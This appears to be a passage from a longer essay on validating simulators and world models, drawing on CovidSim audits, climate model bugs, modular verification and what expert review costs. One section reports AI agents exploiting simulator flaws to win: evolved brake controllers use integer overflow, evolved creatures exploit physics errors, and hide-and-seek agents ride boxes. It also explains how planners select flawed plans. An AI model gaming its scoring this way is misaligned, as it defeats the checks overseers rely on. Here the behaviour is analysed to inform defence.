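*Software engineering standards for epidemiological models* (Horner and Symons, 2020) gives a more careful account, based on reading the public version, running some of it, and analysing its structure with software. The program had about 10,000 executable statements in some 30 files, with half of the code in a single file. About half of the code was extremely complex by a common measure, roughly the number of routes a program can take through it. Most of this complexity came from "if" statements inside other "if" statements, so a reader had to keep long chains of conditions in mind. The program did little to check whether its inputs were plausible. Horner and Symons doubted that anyone but its authors could use it reliably.

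Horner and Symons found no public specification or test plan for CovidSim, which matters more for validation than the untidy code. They reject some programmers' claim that code documents itself, because code determines what a computer will do but doesn't show what its programmers intended. If one line of a program halves the number of contacts between schoolchildren, a reader without a specification can't tell whether this is a mistake or a deliberate assumption. CovidSim was therefore explicit only in a weak sense, because many of its statements had no documented meaning.

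Horner and Symons cite studies in which software written without a formal process had at least ten times as many errors as software written with one. That is a good reason to expect errors in CovidSim, but it doesn't show how much any error changed the predicted number of deaths. They did not examine the epidemiology, and their findings are not a list of wrong results.

Researchers at the University of Edinburgh found a bug in CovidSim by running it. The program builds a network of people and places, and can save it to a file for reuse. The researchers ran the program twice with the same settings, but the second run loaded the network that the first had saved. According to Fox News' *Britain set to extend COVID-19 lockdown as other European countries begin to reopen*, they reported that the results were "quite different".

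A post by Holsti in a programming newsgroup attributes the difference to the way the program used random numbers. A simulator usually takes these from a long list that a starting number, or seed, completely determines. Suppose the first number on the list determines whether Ann catches the virus, the second whether Ben does, and the third whether Carla does. If one option makes the program use an extra number at the start, Ann gets Ben's number, Ben gets Carla's, and every later event in the epidemic may change. This shift doesn't affect the statistics of many runs, so the bug was less serious than it looked. The shift can still mislead someone who compares a single run with school closures to a single run without them, because part of the difference will be due to chance.

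Attempts to reproduce Report 9 mostly succeeded. Stephen Eglen, co-founder of Codecheck, a service that tests whether scientific code gives the published results, reran CovidSim. The University of Cambridge, where Eglen works, reported that most of his figures were within 5% of those in Report 9 and that the main findings held. Imperial College London's *Codecheck confirms reproducibility of COVID-19 model results* attributes the differences partly to new population data and to averaging ten runs instead of using one. Another team obtained Report 9's exact results from the original code, but only on a particular cloud computing service.

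This record is better than that of most published epidemic models. When researchers tried to reproduce 100 highly cited articles on infectious disease modelling, they fully succeeded with only 11 and partly with another 22. But reproducing a result shows only that the program gives the same answer again, and Eglen did not review the epidemiology.

The most informative tests treated CovidSim as a black box. A team of computational scientists counted 940 input parameters and examined how much the predictions depended on them. Many parameters, such as those for vaccines that did not yet exist, had no effect on the scenarios studied. With advice from CovidSim's developers, the team chose 60 to examine, then used exploratory runs to narrow these to 19. They gave each of the 19 a range of plausible values and ran the program 3,000 times for each of two scenarios from Report 9.

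Three parameters accounted for about half of the variation in predicted deaths in one scenario and two-thirds in the other:

- how long people carry the virus before they become infectious
- how much social distancing reduces contacts
- how soon people with symptoms begin to isolate

CovidSim also magnified the uncertainty in its inputs. On average, the inputs had a standard deviation of 19.5% of their mean. For predicted deaths, the figure was 61% in the first scenario, about three times as much, and 39% in the second. Report 9 had predicted 8,700 deaths in the first scenario. The average of the new runs was nearly twice that, and a few unlikely runs predicted five or six times as many.

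Britain had far more deaths than the first scenario predicted, and the second scenario's range of predictions didn't fit the deaths well either. In both, infections started to rise too late, so the epidemic had probably begun earlier than Report 9 assumed. The team pointed out that Report 9 never claimed to forecast the coming months exactly. Its main message was that Britain would need several measures at once and that doing nothing would be disastrous. A separate study from Edinburgh was more favourable. Imperial College London's *BMJ study confirms Imperial COVID-19 projections* reports that CovidSim produced good forecasts, but this account comes from the institution that developed the model.

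| Discovery about CovidSim | How people made it |
|---|---|
| Tangled code, with few checks on inputs | Reading, with help from analysis software |
| No public specification or test plan | Looking through the published files |
| Different results after loading a saved network | Running the program twice |
| Random numbers as the cause of that difference | Tracing the fault through the program |
| Report 9's main findings are reproducible | Running |
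| Three parameters drive at least half of the variation | Running the program thousands of times |
| The simulated epidemic starts too late | Running, then comparing with recorded deaths |

Reading the code gave strong reasons to suspect the model, and running it showed how wrong the predictions might be. Publishing the code made much of this possible, and outsiders could also have rerun a published neural network thousands of times. But readability made the results more useful. Because the three parameters had names and meanings, epidemiologists knew that better measurements of the virus's latent period would improve the forecast. They could not have learned what to measure from a list of the three most influential weights in a neural network.

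None of these tests could reveal much about what CovidSim left out. The team that analyzed the 940 parameters took the program's structure as given and noted that missing epidemiological processes were a separate source of uncertainty. An expert might notice an omission by reading a description of the model's assumptions. Peer-reviewed papers from 2005 and 2006 had described the influenza model that CovidSim was based on, but the code was undocumented, so a reader could not easily check whether the program matched the papers.

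### Climate models

CovidSim was research code that one person had begun and few others had used, so it may be a poor guide to what readers can do with a well-kept simulator. Large teams maintain the leading climate models for decades. *Engineering the Software for Understanding Climate Change* (Steve Easterbrook and Timothy Johns, 2009) describes how scientists at the UK Met Office check changes to their model. Colleagues review changes to the code, but the scientists also treat each change as an experiment, running the model with and without it and comparing the results with each other and with observations. If a change isn't meant to affect the results, they can check that the output is identical to the last digit.

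In *Assessing climate model software quality* (2012), Jon Pipitone and Steve Easterbrook counted the defects that teams had reported or fixed in three climate models and compared the totals with the amount of code. All three had very low defect densities compared with well-known open-source programs of similar size.

A defect count includes only the defects that somebody noticed. A program that crashes gets a bug report, but a mistake that makes clouds slightly too bright may look like one of the many approximations that every climate model contains. A low count could mean that the code has few errors, that its errors are hard to recognise, or both.

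The American climate model CESM2 had an error of the second kind. It reproduced twentieth-century warming well. It also predicted that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the planet by more than 5°C, which was higher than most other models predicted but not obviously wrong. Jiang Zhu and colleagues then used it to simulate the last ice age, and the planet came out more than 11°C colder than before industrialisation. Evidence such as ocean sediments suggests it was about 6°C colder.

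To find the cause of the excess cooling, the researchers replaced parts of the model's treatment of clouds with older versions and simulated the ice age again. *LGM Paleoclimate Constraints Inform Cloud Parameterizations and Equilibrium Climate Sensitivity in CESM2* (2022) traces much of the problem to an inappropriate upper limit on the number of ice particles in clouds. Removing the limit and calculating cloud processes in shorter time steps eliminated most of the excess cooling and lowered the predicted warming from doubled carbon dioxide to about 4°C.

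The limit was in the source code, where any climate scientist could have read it. Simulations often cap quantities to stay stable, so it would not have looked like a mistake. Scientists suspected it only after the model gave an implausible result for an ice age, when conditions were very different. Simulating the twentieth century had not revealed the error because conditions were too similar to those in which scientists had developed the model. Because the code was readable, they could then swap one cloud scheme for another and trace the fault to the limit. With a single neural network trained to predict the climate, they would have seen the same implausible ice age but would have had no separate cloud scheme to replace.

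### Agents that exploit a simulator's mistakes

Climate scientists chose the ice age because it was a demanding test. An AI system that learns or plans inside a simulator also produces unusual conditions, though perhaps nobody intended them as a test.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, by Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and many colleagues (2020), collects researchers' examples of digital evolution, a search method in which a program makes many random variations of a design, keeps those that score best, and varies them again. In the 1990s, Robert Feldt used it to design controllers for the brakes that stop aircraft on a carrier's deck. A good controller had to stop the plane without putting too much force on it or its pilot. Feldt expected a long search, but nearly perfect controllers appeared almost at once.

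The controllers were applying enormous braking forces. The program stored each force as a number with a maximum size, and anything larger rolled over to zero, like an old car's odometer. The simulator therefore recorded no force on the pilot and gave the controllers perfect scores. Anyone who read the force calculation could have understood it, but they would have noticed the flaw only if they had considered a brake strong enough to destroy the plane. Testing sensible controllers wouldn't have revealed it either.

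Other examples come from Karl Sims, who evolved simulated creatures that could swim and jump. His simulator calculated movement in short steps, with a small error in each. Some creatures twitched tiny body parts very fast, which accumulated the errors and drove them through the water at impossible speeds. Others knocked two of their own corners together, which triggered a fault in the collision code and threw them into the air. Sims had to correct these faults before the creatures evolved realistic movement.

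*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker et al., 2019) describes similar behaviour in agents that OpenAI trained to play hide-and-seek. The agents could move boxes and ramps around a simulated room. Seekers scored when they could see the hiders, who scored for staying out of sight. The hiders learned to build shelters and lock the ramps in place. After several hundred million games, the seekers learned to climb onto a box and ride it across the room to look over the shelter's walls. This worked because the simulator let an agent push itself along even when it wasn't touching the floor. Some hiders also forced ramps out of the room by exploiting the way the simulator handled contact between objects.

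Agents could ride the boxes because the researchers had decided how agents move without considering one that stands on a box it is holding. This was not a programming bug, since the code did what they had written. A reader could have agreed with the rules for movement and for holding boxes without foreseeing their combined effect.

The tank rules contain a similar flaw. While the valve is open, 30 litres leave each minute, and the volume never falls below zero. Suppose the tank is empty, the pump is on and the valve is open. Each minute 20 litres enter and 30 leave, but the volume stays at zero, so 10 of the litres that leave never entered the tank. An operator would rarely run the tank like this, and the proof that it never overflows is unaffected. But a planner set to maximise water delivery would keep the tank empty all day and overestimate the delivery by 14,400 litres.

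Planners find such flaws partly because they try so many plans. If one plan in a million triggers a flaw, 3,000 random tests have only a 0.3% chance of triggering it. A planner that tries ten million random plans will trigger it about ten times, and if the flaw raises the score, the planner will choose one of those plans. Learning agents don't need to find the whole trick by luck, because an accidental twitch that gives a creature a little free speed earns a higher score, so the search keeps it and builds on it.

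Choosing the highest score also makes otherwise harmless errors misleading. Suppose a planner compares 1,000 plans that would each save 100 litres of water, and the simulator's prediction for each plan is off by a random amount with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 litres. Ordinary tests would find no bias in these predictions. But the planner picks the plan with the highest prediction, which will be about 132 litres on average, or about 149 if it compares a million plans. Decision theorists call this overestimate the optimizer's curse, and it tends to grow as the planner compares more plans.

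A safety proof doesn't remove this problem. A planner limited to actions that are provably safe in the world model will still pick the most rewarding of them. Some may be rewarding because the model omits a danger that would have ruled them out. The error rate ε in Dalrymple and colleagues' bound therefore has to hold for the plans the planner chooses, not just for typical use.

Guidance on simulators has begun to take such conditions into account. Stanford Law School's 2026 framework ties validation to intended use, as Sargent does. It calls for real-world validation before anyone deploys a system trained in simulation, and for developers to measure whether the system behaves safely at the edge of the conditions in which the simulator has proved reliable. These requirements are sensible, but they don't include a method for finding that edge.

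One practical way to test the tank model is to have a planner search it for high-scoring plans and show the best ones to the operator. Without reading the rules, she will notice if an empty tank delivers more water than the pump puts in. The same method works on a neural network. The engineer can then correct the written model by limiting the outflow to the water available, and run the search again. If the new plans look reasonable, the model has passed a much harder test than 3,000 random trials, though a stronger planner might still find a flaw that this one missed.

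## Whether checking the parts validates the whole

When a model is too large for anyone to read in full, specialists can each check the modules they know about. If each of ten modules can be in ten states, the whole model can be in ten billion, but checking the modules separately means going through only 100.

### A rule for joining modules

Computer scientists call the logic behind the method assume-guarantee reasoning. For each module, they state what it needs from its surroundings and what it provides in return:

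- If H holds, module A guarantees G.
- If G holds, module B works.
- Therefore, if H holds, A and B work together.

For the water tank, let H be the assumption that the pump delivers at most 20 litres a minute. Given H, the tank module, which includes the controller, guarantees G, that a tank starting below 970 litres stays below that level. Module B describes the pipe under the valve, and a plumber has checked that the pipe won't burst while the tank holds less than 970 litres. The engineer and the plumber never read each other's work, but together they have shown that the pump can't burst the pipe if H holds and the tank starts below 970 litres.

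The rule also limits how much people have to recheck after a change. If the plant buys a 60-litre pump, H becomes false, and the engineer has to revise the tank module. If he lowers the controller's cut-off from 950 to 910 litres, the tank again stays below 970, and the plumber's check is still valid.

The rule can't make up for an unwritten assumption, such as the tank module's assumption that the pipe never fills. The engineer measured the valve's flow at 30 litres a minute with the pipe disconnected, but perhaps only 10 get out when the pipe is full. Starting from 900 litres with the pump off, the model predicts an empty tank after half an hour, but the real tank would still hold 600 litres. Neither module's check included a valve draining into a full pipe.

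Modules that rely on each other cause a different problem. Suppose each of two tanks spills into the other when it overflows. One engineer proves that the left tank never overflows as long as the right one doesn't, and another proves the reverse. Both statements are still true if both tanks overflow, so together they don't rule out an overflow. To fix this, each engineer can prove that if neither tank has overflowed so far, their own tank won't overflow in the next minute. Then if both tanks start out safe, they are safe after one minute, therefore after two, and so on. This works only if each proof relies on what the other tank did in earlier minutes, not on what it is doing now.

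### How errors cross from one module to the next

A module of a world model usually gives a prediction with some error rather than an exact guarantee. Suppose engineers have validated the pipe module for flows of up to 100 litres a minute, and another module predicts a flow of 98, give or take 5%. The real flow could be between 93.1 and 102.9. The software raises no alarm because 98 is below 100, even though the real flow may exceed the validated limit. To stay within the validated range, the engineers should trust the pipe module only when the predicted flow is at most 100/1.05, or about 95 litres a minute.

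Errors can also grow along a chain of modules. If ten modules each multiply the result by a factor that may be 5% too high, the final figure may be 63% too high (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). Real modules may dampen errors, or magnify them as CovidSim did.

A similar calculation gives the chance that every module is right. If ten modules are each right with probability 0.99, and their errors are independent, all ten are right with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90. With a hundred modules, the probability is about 0.37. For all ten modules to be right with probability 0.99, each has to be right with probability of about 0.999.

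Modules that share a cause of error don't fail independently. If all ten modules take their data from one sensor that fails 1% of the time, and they go wrong only when it fails, then all ten are right 99% of the time and wrong together the other 1%. When each of ten modules is right 99% of the time, the chance that all ten are right lies between 0.90 and 0.99 however their errors are related, so dependence can hardly make it lower than it would be if the errors were independent. Dependence is a much bigger problem when people use one module to check another. Two independent flow models, each wrong 1% of the time, are both wrong once in 10,000 cases. If they share a cause of error, they may both be wrong once in 100, and may give the same wrong answer.

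Climate scientists often treat agreement between models as a reason for confidence. Pirtle and Meyer (2010) point out that the agreement's significance depends on how independent the models are, which is hard to judge from their history. In one study, researchers expected similar errors from four atmospheric models that had all started from the same code. Three of the models also used the same method for calculating the effects of rising humid air, but even their errors didn't group together. Differences in how the models treated land and radiation apparently mattered more.

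All these figures count errors inside modules. They would not include the case of the full pipe, because each module was right under the conditions in which someone had checked it.

### Valid models that do not combine

The US Department of Defense spent years trying to build military simulations from reusable parts. Researchers call this goal composability, the ability to select components and combine them in different ways for different purposes. Weisel's dissertation, *Models, Composability, and Validity* (2004), distinguishes syntactic composability, which is whether the components can be connected, from semantic composability, which is whether the combination is meaningful.

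In a 2021 email discussion among modellers, one participant recalled that Petty had proved that nobody can say whether two valid models are still valid when combined. Morse (2021), in *Credibility “for EACH USE”*, repeated the claim, but suggested that attaching validation reports to models would still help people find components that might fit together. Waites (2021), in the same discussion, thought the result very likely true in general and asked to see the proof. The claim is easy to believe if it is only about what follows from the validity of the parts, and the tank with the full pipe is an example. It does not rule out conclusions that also use facts about how the parts connect, as the assume-guarantee rule requires.

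Waites gave an exception of this kind. If a system's rate of change is the sum of two parts, a program can alternate short steps of each part, and the error shrinks as the steps get shorter. For the tank, it could simulate a second of pumping and then a second of draining. But this shows only that the program solves the combined equation. If a full pipe slows the valve and the equation doesn't include that effect, shorter steps won't correct the omission.

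The Defense Department's simulation office asked the research organisation RAND to find out why composability was so hard. Davis and Anderson (2004) summarise the RAND study in *Prospects for composability of models and simulations*. They report that a decade of effort had achieved only limited success, and advise the department to stop overselling composability. Better software addresses only some of the obstacles, which the full study, published in 2003, sorts into four groups: the complexity of the system being modelled, the difficulty of the purpose, the state of the science and technology, and human matters such as management and staff knowledge.

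*Composability* (Davis, 2006) builds on that study and distinguishes five things that must be right for a combination to be meaningful. The water examples are illustrations.

| Requirement | Meaning | How the tank and pipe modules could fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | One model can read the other's output | The tank module writes a decimal comma and the pipe module expects a point |
| Semantics | Both models give the data the same meaning | One uses litres and the other gallons |
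| Pragmatics | A term keeps its meaning in each model's context | "Outflow" is one valve's flow in the tank module and the whole plant's in the pipe module |
| Assumptions | One model calculates the data in a way that suits the other | The tank module calculates the flow into an empty pipe |
| Validity | The assumptions are true | Both modules have a 20-litre pump, but the plant has a 60-litre one |

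The standard protocols for connecting simulations deal with syntax. Someone who reads the modules can find problems with meaning and context, but only if the modellers documented both. Davis complains that most model builders go straight to programming and leave little documentation. Comparing the modules can't reveal the false assumption in the table's last row, because the modules share it.

Davis considers "plug and play" dangerous even as an ideal. Contractors will promise it because the customer asks for it, then deliver components that fit together within one narrow area. They will have good reasons not to mention the limits, so managers may never learn that they need to fund work on the remaining problems. A developer who sells a world model as a set of fully audited modules would have similar incentives.

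### Modules that modellers tune together

Separate checks also require each module to be right or wrong by itself. Lenhard and Winsberg (2010), in *Holism, entrenchment, and the future of climate model pluralism*, argue that the modules of climate models don't meet this requirement. They call this modularity "fuzzy" because the modules interact throughout a run, and the simulated climate results from those interactions. Modellers also build new modules to suit existing ones, and later parts come to depend on the local fixes, or kludges, that programmers add over the years. Lenhard and Winsberg conclude that it becomes impossible to assess each module's merits independently, and so to tell how much it contributes to the model's successes and failures.

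*Holism, or the Erosion of Modularity* (Lenhard, 2016) extends the argument to simulation in general and explains the role of tuning. Climate models can't represent the molecular details of how air takes up moisture, so they use adjustable numbers, many of which have no clear physical meaning. Modellers choose values that make the whole model match observations such as average cloud cover. Every module has some errors, and tuning makes these errors offset one another.

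Suppose the tank's pump delivers 20 litres a minute and a crack leaks 2, so the tank gains 18. The pump module wrongly sets the inflow at 24. The engineer can't measure the leak, so he adjusts the leak module until the model predicts the correct gain, which gives a leak of 6. Later a technician measures the pump and corrects the inflow to 20. The model now predicts a gain of 14 instead of 18, which is worse than before. A team that judged every change by the overall fit would reject this correction, although it makes the pump module right.

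O'Loughlin (2023), in *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons*, replies that climate scientists trace errors to particular modules quite often. When one American model produced surface temperatures that were too high with new emissions data, scientists ran it nearly 300 times in different configurations and found that the main cause was how it produced clouds. In an older case, researchers calculated how much heat the oceans would have to carry in each of 15 atmospheric models. In some models, the heat flowed north across much of the Southern Hemisphere, which is the wrong direction. The researchers suspected the clouds, so they replaced the models' figures for the effect of clouds on radiation with observed ones, and the calculated heat flow changed to the right direction.

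Lenhard and Winsberg supported their view with large comparison projects, in which scientists mostly failed to explain why models disagreed. O'Loughlin suggests another reason for those failures. The first such project included 31 modelling groups. Their models differed in many ways at once, and people outside a group rarely knew how it had built and tuned its model. Scientists have done better when they compared a few models they knew well. In a study of four models, for example, they traced one model's unusual ozone results to a set of chemical reactions it left out.

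*Moving beyond post-hoc XAI* (O'Loughlin, Li and colleagues, 2023), the reply that climate scientists co-wrote, accepts that the modularity is fuzzy but argues that understanding a model's components is a matter of degree and regularly leads to improvements. This seems right, and it refutes the claim that nobody can ever assign an error to a module. It gives less support to validating modules separately. In the cloud examples, scientists started from an error in the whole model's results, and in one of them they found the cause by running the whole model hundreds of times. Checking the cloud module by itself might have found nothing wrong. In *A practical philosophy of complex climate modelling* (2015), the climate scientists Schmidt and Sherwood also recommend testing whether the whole model predicts better than simpler methods.

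### Bugs at the edges of proofs

The best evidence for checking modules comes from software with formal proofs. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each stores copies of data on several servers and keeps the copies consistent by following a set of rules called a protocol. Such protocols are hard to program correctly, and the developers had proved that their programs followed them. The researchers read the code, tested how the systems handled problems such as lost messages and crashes, and found 16 bugs.

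| Part of the system | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Verified protocols | 0 | None |
| Code that connects them to the network, disks and users | 11 | Servers applied an old update again when the network duplicated a message |
| Specifications | 2 | A server could carry out one request twice and still meet the specification |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool reported that a program had passed when the proving software had crashed |

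They spent more than eight months on the search and looked specifically for errors in the protocols. In four widely used systems without such proofs, they counted 12 protocol bugs that people had reported within a year. They warn against comparing the totals, since those systems are much larger and have many more users. Still, the proofs appear to have been effective for the modules they covered.

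The failure involving the duplicated message is a clear case of a false assumption. The algorithm behind Chapar requires a reliable network, but Chapar's servers communicated by a method that can lose or repeat messages. As a result, a user could see the reply to a message while the message had reverted to an older version. Chapar's developers answered that the guarantee holds if the network has the stated properties. In terms of the rule, they were right that A guarantees G under H, but H was false, so users were not getting G.

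Another bug involved an unstated assumption. When a Verdi server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the server helping it catch up ran out of one kind of memory and crashed. The faulty function was generated from verified code, but the proof didn't cover memory. Nine of the eleven bugs in the connecting code could make servers crash or hang. Antithesis, a software-testing company, has since found bugs in other programs built on Verdi's protocol, and notes that the protocol's formal specification omits practical matters such as replacing a server.

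Modularity made the remaining errors easier to look for. They were concentrated in parts that typically had only a few hundred lines, and Fonseca and colleagues built a set of tests for those parts that detects 13 of the 16 bugs. One test looks for omissions in a specification by disabling random pieces of the program and rerunning the proof. If the proof still succeeds, the specification doesn't require the disabled piece. In IronFleet, this test exposed the gap about repeated requests, although for one function it took about 8,000 attempts on average.

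The researchers also combined IronFleet's specification with one for a simple counter, which should go up by one with each request. They could then prove that a single request might leave the counter at any value. Many people could read the specification without noticing the gap, but nobody would accept a counter that behaved this way.

Three research prototypes are a small sample, and their modules are easier to separate than those of most world models because a server can affect another server only by sending it a message. Closing schools during an epidemic changes how parents work, how people travel and how many nurses can come to the hospital, and any of these connections may be missing from the declared inputs of an epidemic model's modules.

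### Languages that record assumptions

If unstated assumptions cause most of the problems, modelling languages could require people to state them. Falkenhainer and Forbus (1991) designed a language in which a modeller writes small fragments, each with its simplifications and the conditions under which it applies. A program then selects the fragments that suit a question. Fragments may contradict one another. For example, one could give the tank a constant outflow of 30 litres for questions about overflow, and another could make the outflow depend on the water's depth for questions about when the tank will run dry.

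Falkenhainer (1991) reports that the original way of dividing up the models' assumptions turned out to be "fundamentally flawed" as the collection of models grew, because it mixed assumptions with different roles. The revised language separates assumptions about level of detail from those about point of view.

Software can use written assumptions to check combinations of models. In *On the Role of Assertions for Conceptual Modeling*, King (2009) compared the stated assumptions of different models and found possible conflicts that ordinary consistency checks had missed. *Towards Semantic Model Composition via Experiments* describes a system that records how each model should behave, then automatically runs experiments to see whether the combined model still behaves that way. Its example joins models of predators and prey. This method addresses the weakness of separate checks by using the properties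 people established for the parts to test the whole.

ARIA's revised Safeguarded AI thesis has increased funding for modelling tools, and language models can now write simulators component by component, as in the tests by Chen and colleagues. Those tests scored the finished simulators but did not measure the work of validating them. No published experiment seems to have measured whether a modular language reduces that work. To test this, one could plant errors within and between the modules of a model, then give it to one group of experts as a single program and to another as modules with written assumptions. The modular version would probably make errors within modules easier to find, but it might make errors between them harder to find if people assigned to one module stopped thinking about the rest. Davis, Overstreet and colleagues (2000), in *Model Composability as a Research Investment*,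 propose a practical measure, the number of days experts need to assemble a working model, and warn against expecting a library of fully tested modules to eliminate that work.

### When module checks carry over

For the checks on the tank and pipe modules to validate the combination, several conditions have to hold:

- The modules affect each other only through the connections that the modellers have declared. Here the pipe must not push back on the valve unless the model includes it.
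- Every assumption that one module makes about another is written down, with its range, units and timing, and the other module guarantees it with its prediction error included.
- Modules that rely on each other do so only through earlier steps, and they start in a safe state.
- Each module has evidence of its own, such as a measurement of the pump, and nobody later adjusts it just to improve the overall fit.
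- Someone has checked against the real plant the assumptions that no module guarantees, such as the pump's maximum flow.

Software can check much of the second and third conditions. The first is the hardest to establish because it requires that no other connections exist, and a reader of either module may have no reason to doubt that. Modelers usually test it by running the assembled model and comparing it with the real system.

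The conditions require people to be able to read the assumptions and guarantees at a module's boundaries, but not the inside of the module. A neural network could predict the flow through the valve if engineers had tested it over a stated range and knew its error. A network can also have parts with known functions. O'Loughlin and colleagues describe climate networks in which researchers built certain layers to enforce the conservation of energy.

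Written ranges also offer some protection against planners that exploit a model's mistakes, because software can reject any plan that would take a module outside the conditions in which people have checked it. The software has to leave a margin for error, or it will accept the plan with a predicted flow of 98 litres.

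## What validation costs domain experts

Every validation method takes time from domain experts, who usually have other work. In the 1970s the Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum, whose group built some of the first expert systems, saw that programmers could write rules quickly but were slow to get the content of those rules from experts. This problem became known as the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. Experts often know more than they can say when asked. The plant operator, for example, might not mention the spring on the valve until she saw a rule that ignored it.

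Language models can now write the first draft, so experts spend more of their time checking. Hassani, Sabetzadeh and Amyot (2025) studied AI-written specifications of food-safety law in *From Law to Gherkin* and concluded that teams who start from such drafts will spend less effort writing and more reviewing.

A reviewer has to work out from the text what each line of a rule is for, which the rule's author already knows. The reviewer also has to know the subject, read the notation and notice what is missing, and few people can do all of this. The French company CLEARSY divides the job between experts. It checks data for the European Train Control System (ETCS), which tells trains how fast and how far they may go. *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* (Lecomte and Germain, 2026) describes how a signalling engineer and a specialist in the notation check whether each clause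 of the official specification has a matching rule. The notation specialist then checks the text of the rule. CLEARSY already required someone other than the author to review every rule, and it now applies this requirement to rules that a language model writes.

### What a review costs

Ten students reviewed the food-safety specifications, and each could earn $150 for 12 reviews. Two students reviewed each specification, so each specification cost $25 to review. Reviewing a regulation with a thousand provisions would cost $25,000 at that rate, and food-safety lawyers charge more than students. Hassani and colleagues did not time the reviews.

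Reading speed gives another estimate. A careful code inspection covers at most about 100 lines an hour. At that speed, one person would need about 100 hours to read CovidSim's 10,000 executable statements. Four readers would need 400 hours between them, equal to ten working weeks for one person, and they would still have to check the numbers against medical evidence.

GPT-6 Astra took 16 minutes to audit a clinical model by querying it, whether or not the model was readable. But the clinical models had 25 inputs, while CovidSim has 940, and a physician would still have to separate the real problems from Astra's many false reports. To compare reading with testing fairly, researchers would have to give readers and testers the same system and budget, then count the errors each group found. Lecomte and Germain have left their figures on reviewer effort per rule to a later paper, so their project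 does not yet provide even the data on readers.

Figures for how long a check takes to run are much easier to find. CLEARSY's software took 7 to 11 seconds to test a small set of track data against one rule, and about five minutes for 42 rules. Almost all the money spent on validation therefore goes to people rather than machine time.

### When experts disagree

Experts who review the same system can reach different answers. In the 1980s the European Commission's Joint Research Centre at Ispra, in Italy, had teams of risk analysts model the same plant and compared their results. *Insights from the benchmark exercises and impact on methodological development* (Poucet, 1991) summarises four of these exercises, which covered system reliability, common cause failures, human error and event sequences. *European benchmark exercise on common cause failure analysis* (1987) describes the second, in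 which ten teams analysed the auxiliary water supply of the Grohnde reactor in Germany.

*Survey of methods used to assess human reliability* (Poucet, 1988) describes an exercise on human error involving fifteen teams from eleven countries. The teams needed three rounds before they were all analysing the same thing. At first they disagreed on what counted as one human error, since a single failure can cover many smaller tasks.

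In the exercise on systems reliability, each team gave a range of error for its estimate. Aniello Amendola reported in 1986 that these ranges were much narrower than the differences between the teams' estimates, which means the teams had been too sure of their own models.

Amendola also worked on a later exercise, which ran from 1998 to 2001 and had seven teams analyse the same ammonia storage plant. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) describes the exercise. The teams had the same documents, visited the site together and had a long exchange of questions and answers with the staff. Six of them estimated how often particular accidents would happen, though not every team gave a figure for every accident. The table converts some of their estimates into years.

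| Accident | Highest estimate | Lowest estimate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The arm that unloads trucks breaks or comes loose | Once in 270 years | Once in 6.7 million years | 25,000 |
| A ten-inch pipe breaks | Once in 2,500 years | Once in 50 million years | 20,000 |
| The arm that unloads ships breaks or comes loose | Once in 170 years | Once in 240,000 years | 1,400 |
| The refrigerated tank ruptures | Once in 1 million years | Once in 100 million years | 100 |
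| A four-inch pipe breaks | Once in 1,400 years | Once in 17,000 years | 12 |

If a regulator had required the ten-inch pipe to break less than once in 100,000 years, the pipe would have passed on two teams' figures and failed on three.

The teams agreed much more closely on which accidents were most and least likely. All six teams that estimated frequencies rated the rupture of a truck's tank as the least likely. The seventh team, which instead counted the safety barriers in the way of each accident, put it among the most likely. Lauridsen and colleagues object that a count of barriers means little unless someone also judges how good each one is.

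Because the models were explicit, the organisers could find out why the estimates differed. For the ten-inch pipe, the teams had assumed lengths from 10 to 900 metres. Some assumed the pipe was in use all year, and another assumed 20 hours a year. They had also taken failure rates from different databases. A plant engineer could settle the pipe's length and hours of use in an afternoon. The experts still disagreed, but readable models turned much of their disagreement into questions that somebody could answer. If six neural networks had given six different frequencies, the organisers would have had no list of assumptions to compare.

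Lawyers differ too, even though the law is already in writing. When Alice Witt and colleagues (2023) had legally trained people turn the same provisions of Australia's Copyright Act into code, their versions differed. Checking the code for technical mistakes made the versions more alike but could not resolve the ambiguities the coders found in the statute itself.

"Fully audited by human domain experts", the condition for Level 3 in Dalrymple and colleagues' ranking, is therefore a weak requirement. Any of the ammonia teams could have audited its own model, found nothing wrong and met the condition, whether its model had the pipe breaking once every 2,500 years or once every 50 million. The requirement would be stronger if two groups had to audit the model separately and publish the disagreements they could not settle. A developer could also keep both figures for the pipe, as Level 3 allows,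 instead of picking one. The first remedy doubles the experts' hours, and the second may rule out actions that are safe only if the lower failure rate is right.

### Examples instead of formulas

An expert who can't read a formula may still be able to judge a specific case. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (Cunha and Macedo, 2025) uses Alloy, a language for describing how things in a system may relate to one another. One exercise requires that "Only students can be enrolled in courses". People learning Alloy often wrote a formula that means "no professor is enrolled in a course" instead. They had assumed that nobody could be both a professor and a student, but the model allows someone to be both.

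A university registrar might not notice the mistake in the formula. But if someone tells her that Ana teaches chemistry, is also a student, and has enrolled in French, she will say this is fine, and software can then report that the formula forbids it.

Writing good examples by hand is tedious, so Cunha and Macedo had GPT-5 write them from the English requirements. They used four small models with 43 requirements, for which students had submitted thousands of wrong formulas. For each requirement, GPT-5 wrote three cases that should be allowed and three that should not. In the first of three runs, 247 of the 258 cases (96%) were valid, and the whole set cost $3.56, or about 8 cents per requirement.

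With one case of each kind, an average of 38% of the wrong formulas for a requirement went undetected. With five of each kind, the average fell to about 6%, but the cases detected every wrong formula for only 5 of the 35 requirements in that test. The test excluded any requirement for which GPT-5 had written an invalid case, and those requirements were often ambiguous. For example, GPT-5 repeatedly took "colleagues" in "A professor cannot teach colleagues" to mean all other professors, as many students had, but the correct answer counted only professors who teach a course together.

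An expert would be most useful for catching that misreading, but none took part in the study. Cunha and Macedo suggest showing examples to domain experts, but they tested the examples against correct formulas they already had, so nobody had to judge whether a case was right. An expert could probably do this quickly. With ten cases for each of 43 requirements, and half a minute per case (an invented figure), she would finish all 430 in under four hours. She would have to do it only once, because software can rerun the approved cases whenever someone changes the model.

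Drawing example paths did not significantly help participants in Hurley and colleagues' grid game, but they had to think of the examples themselves. The result is therefore weak evidence against having software supply the cases, which removes that step.

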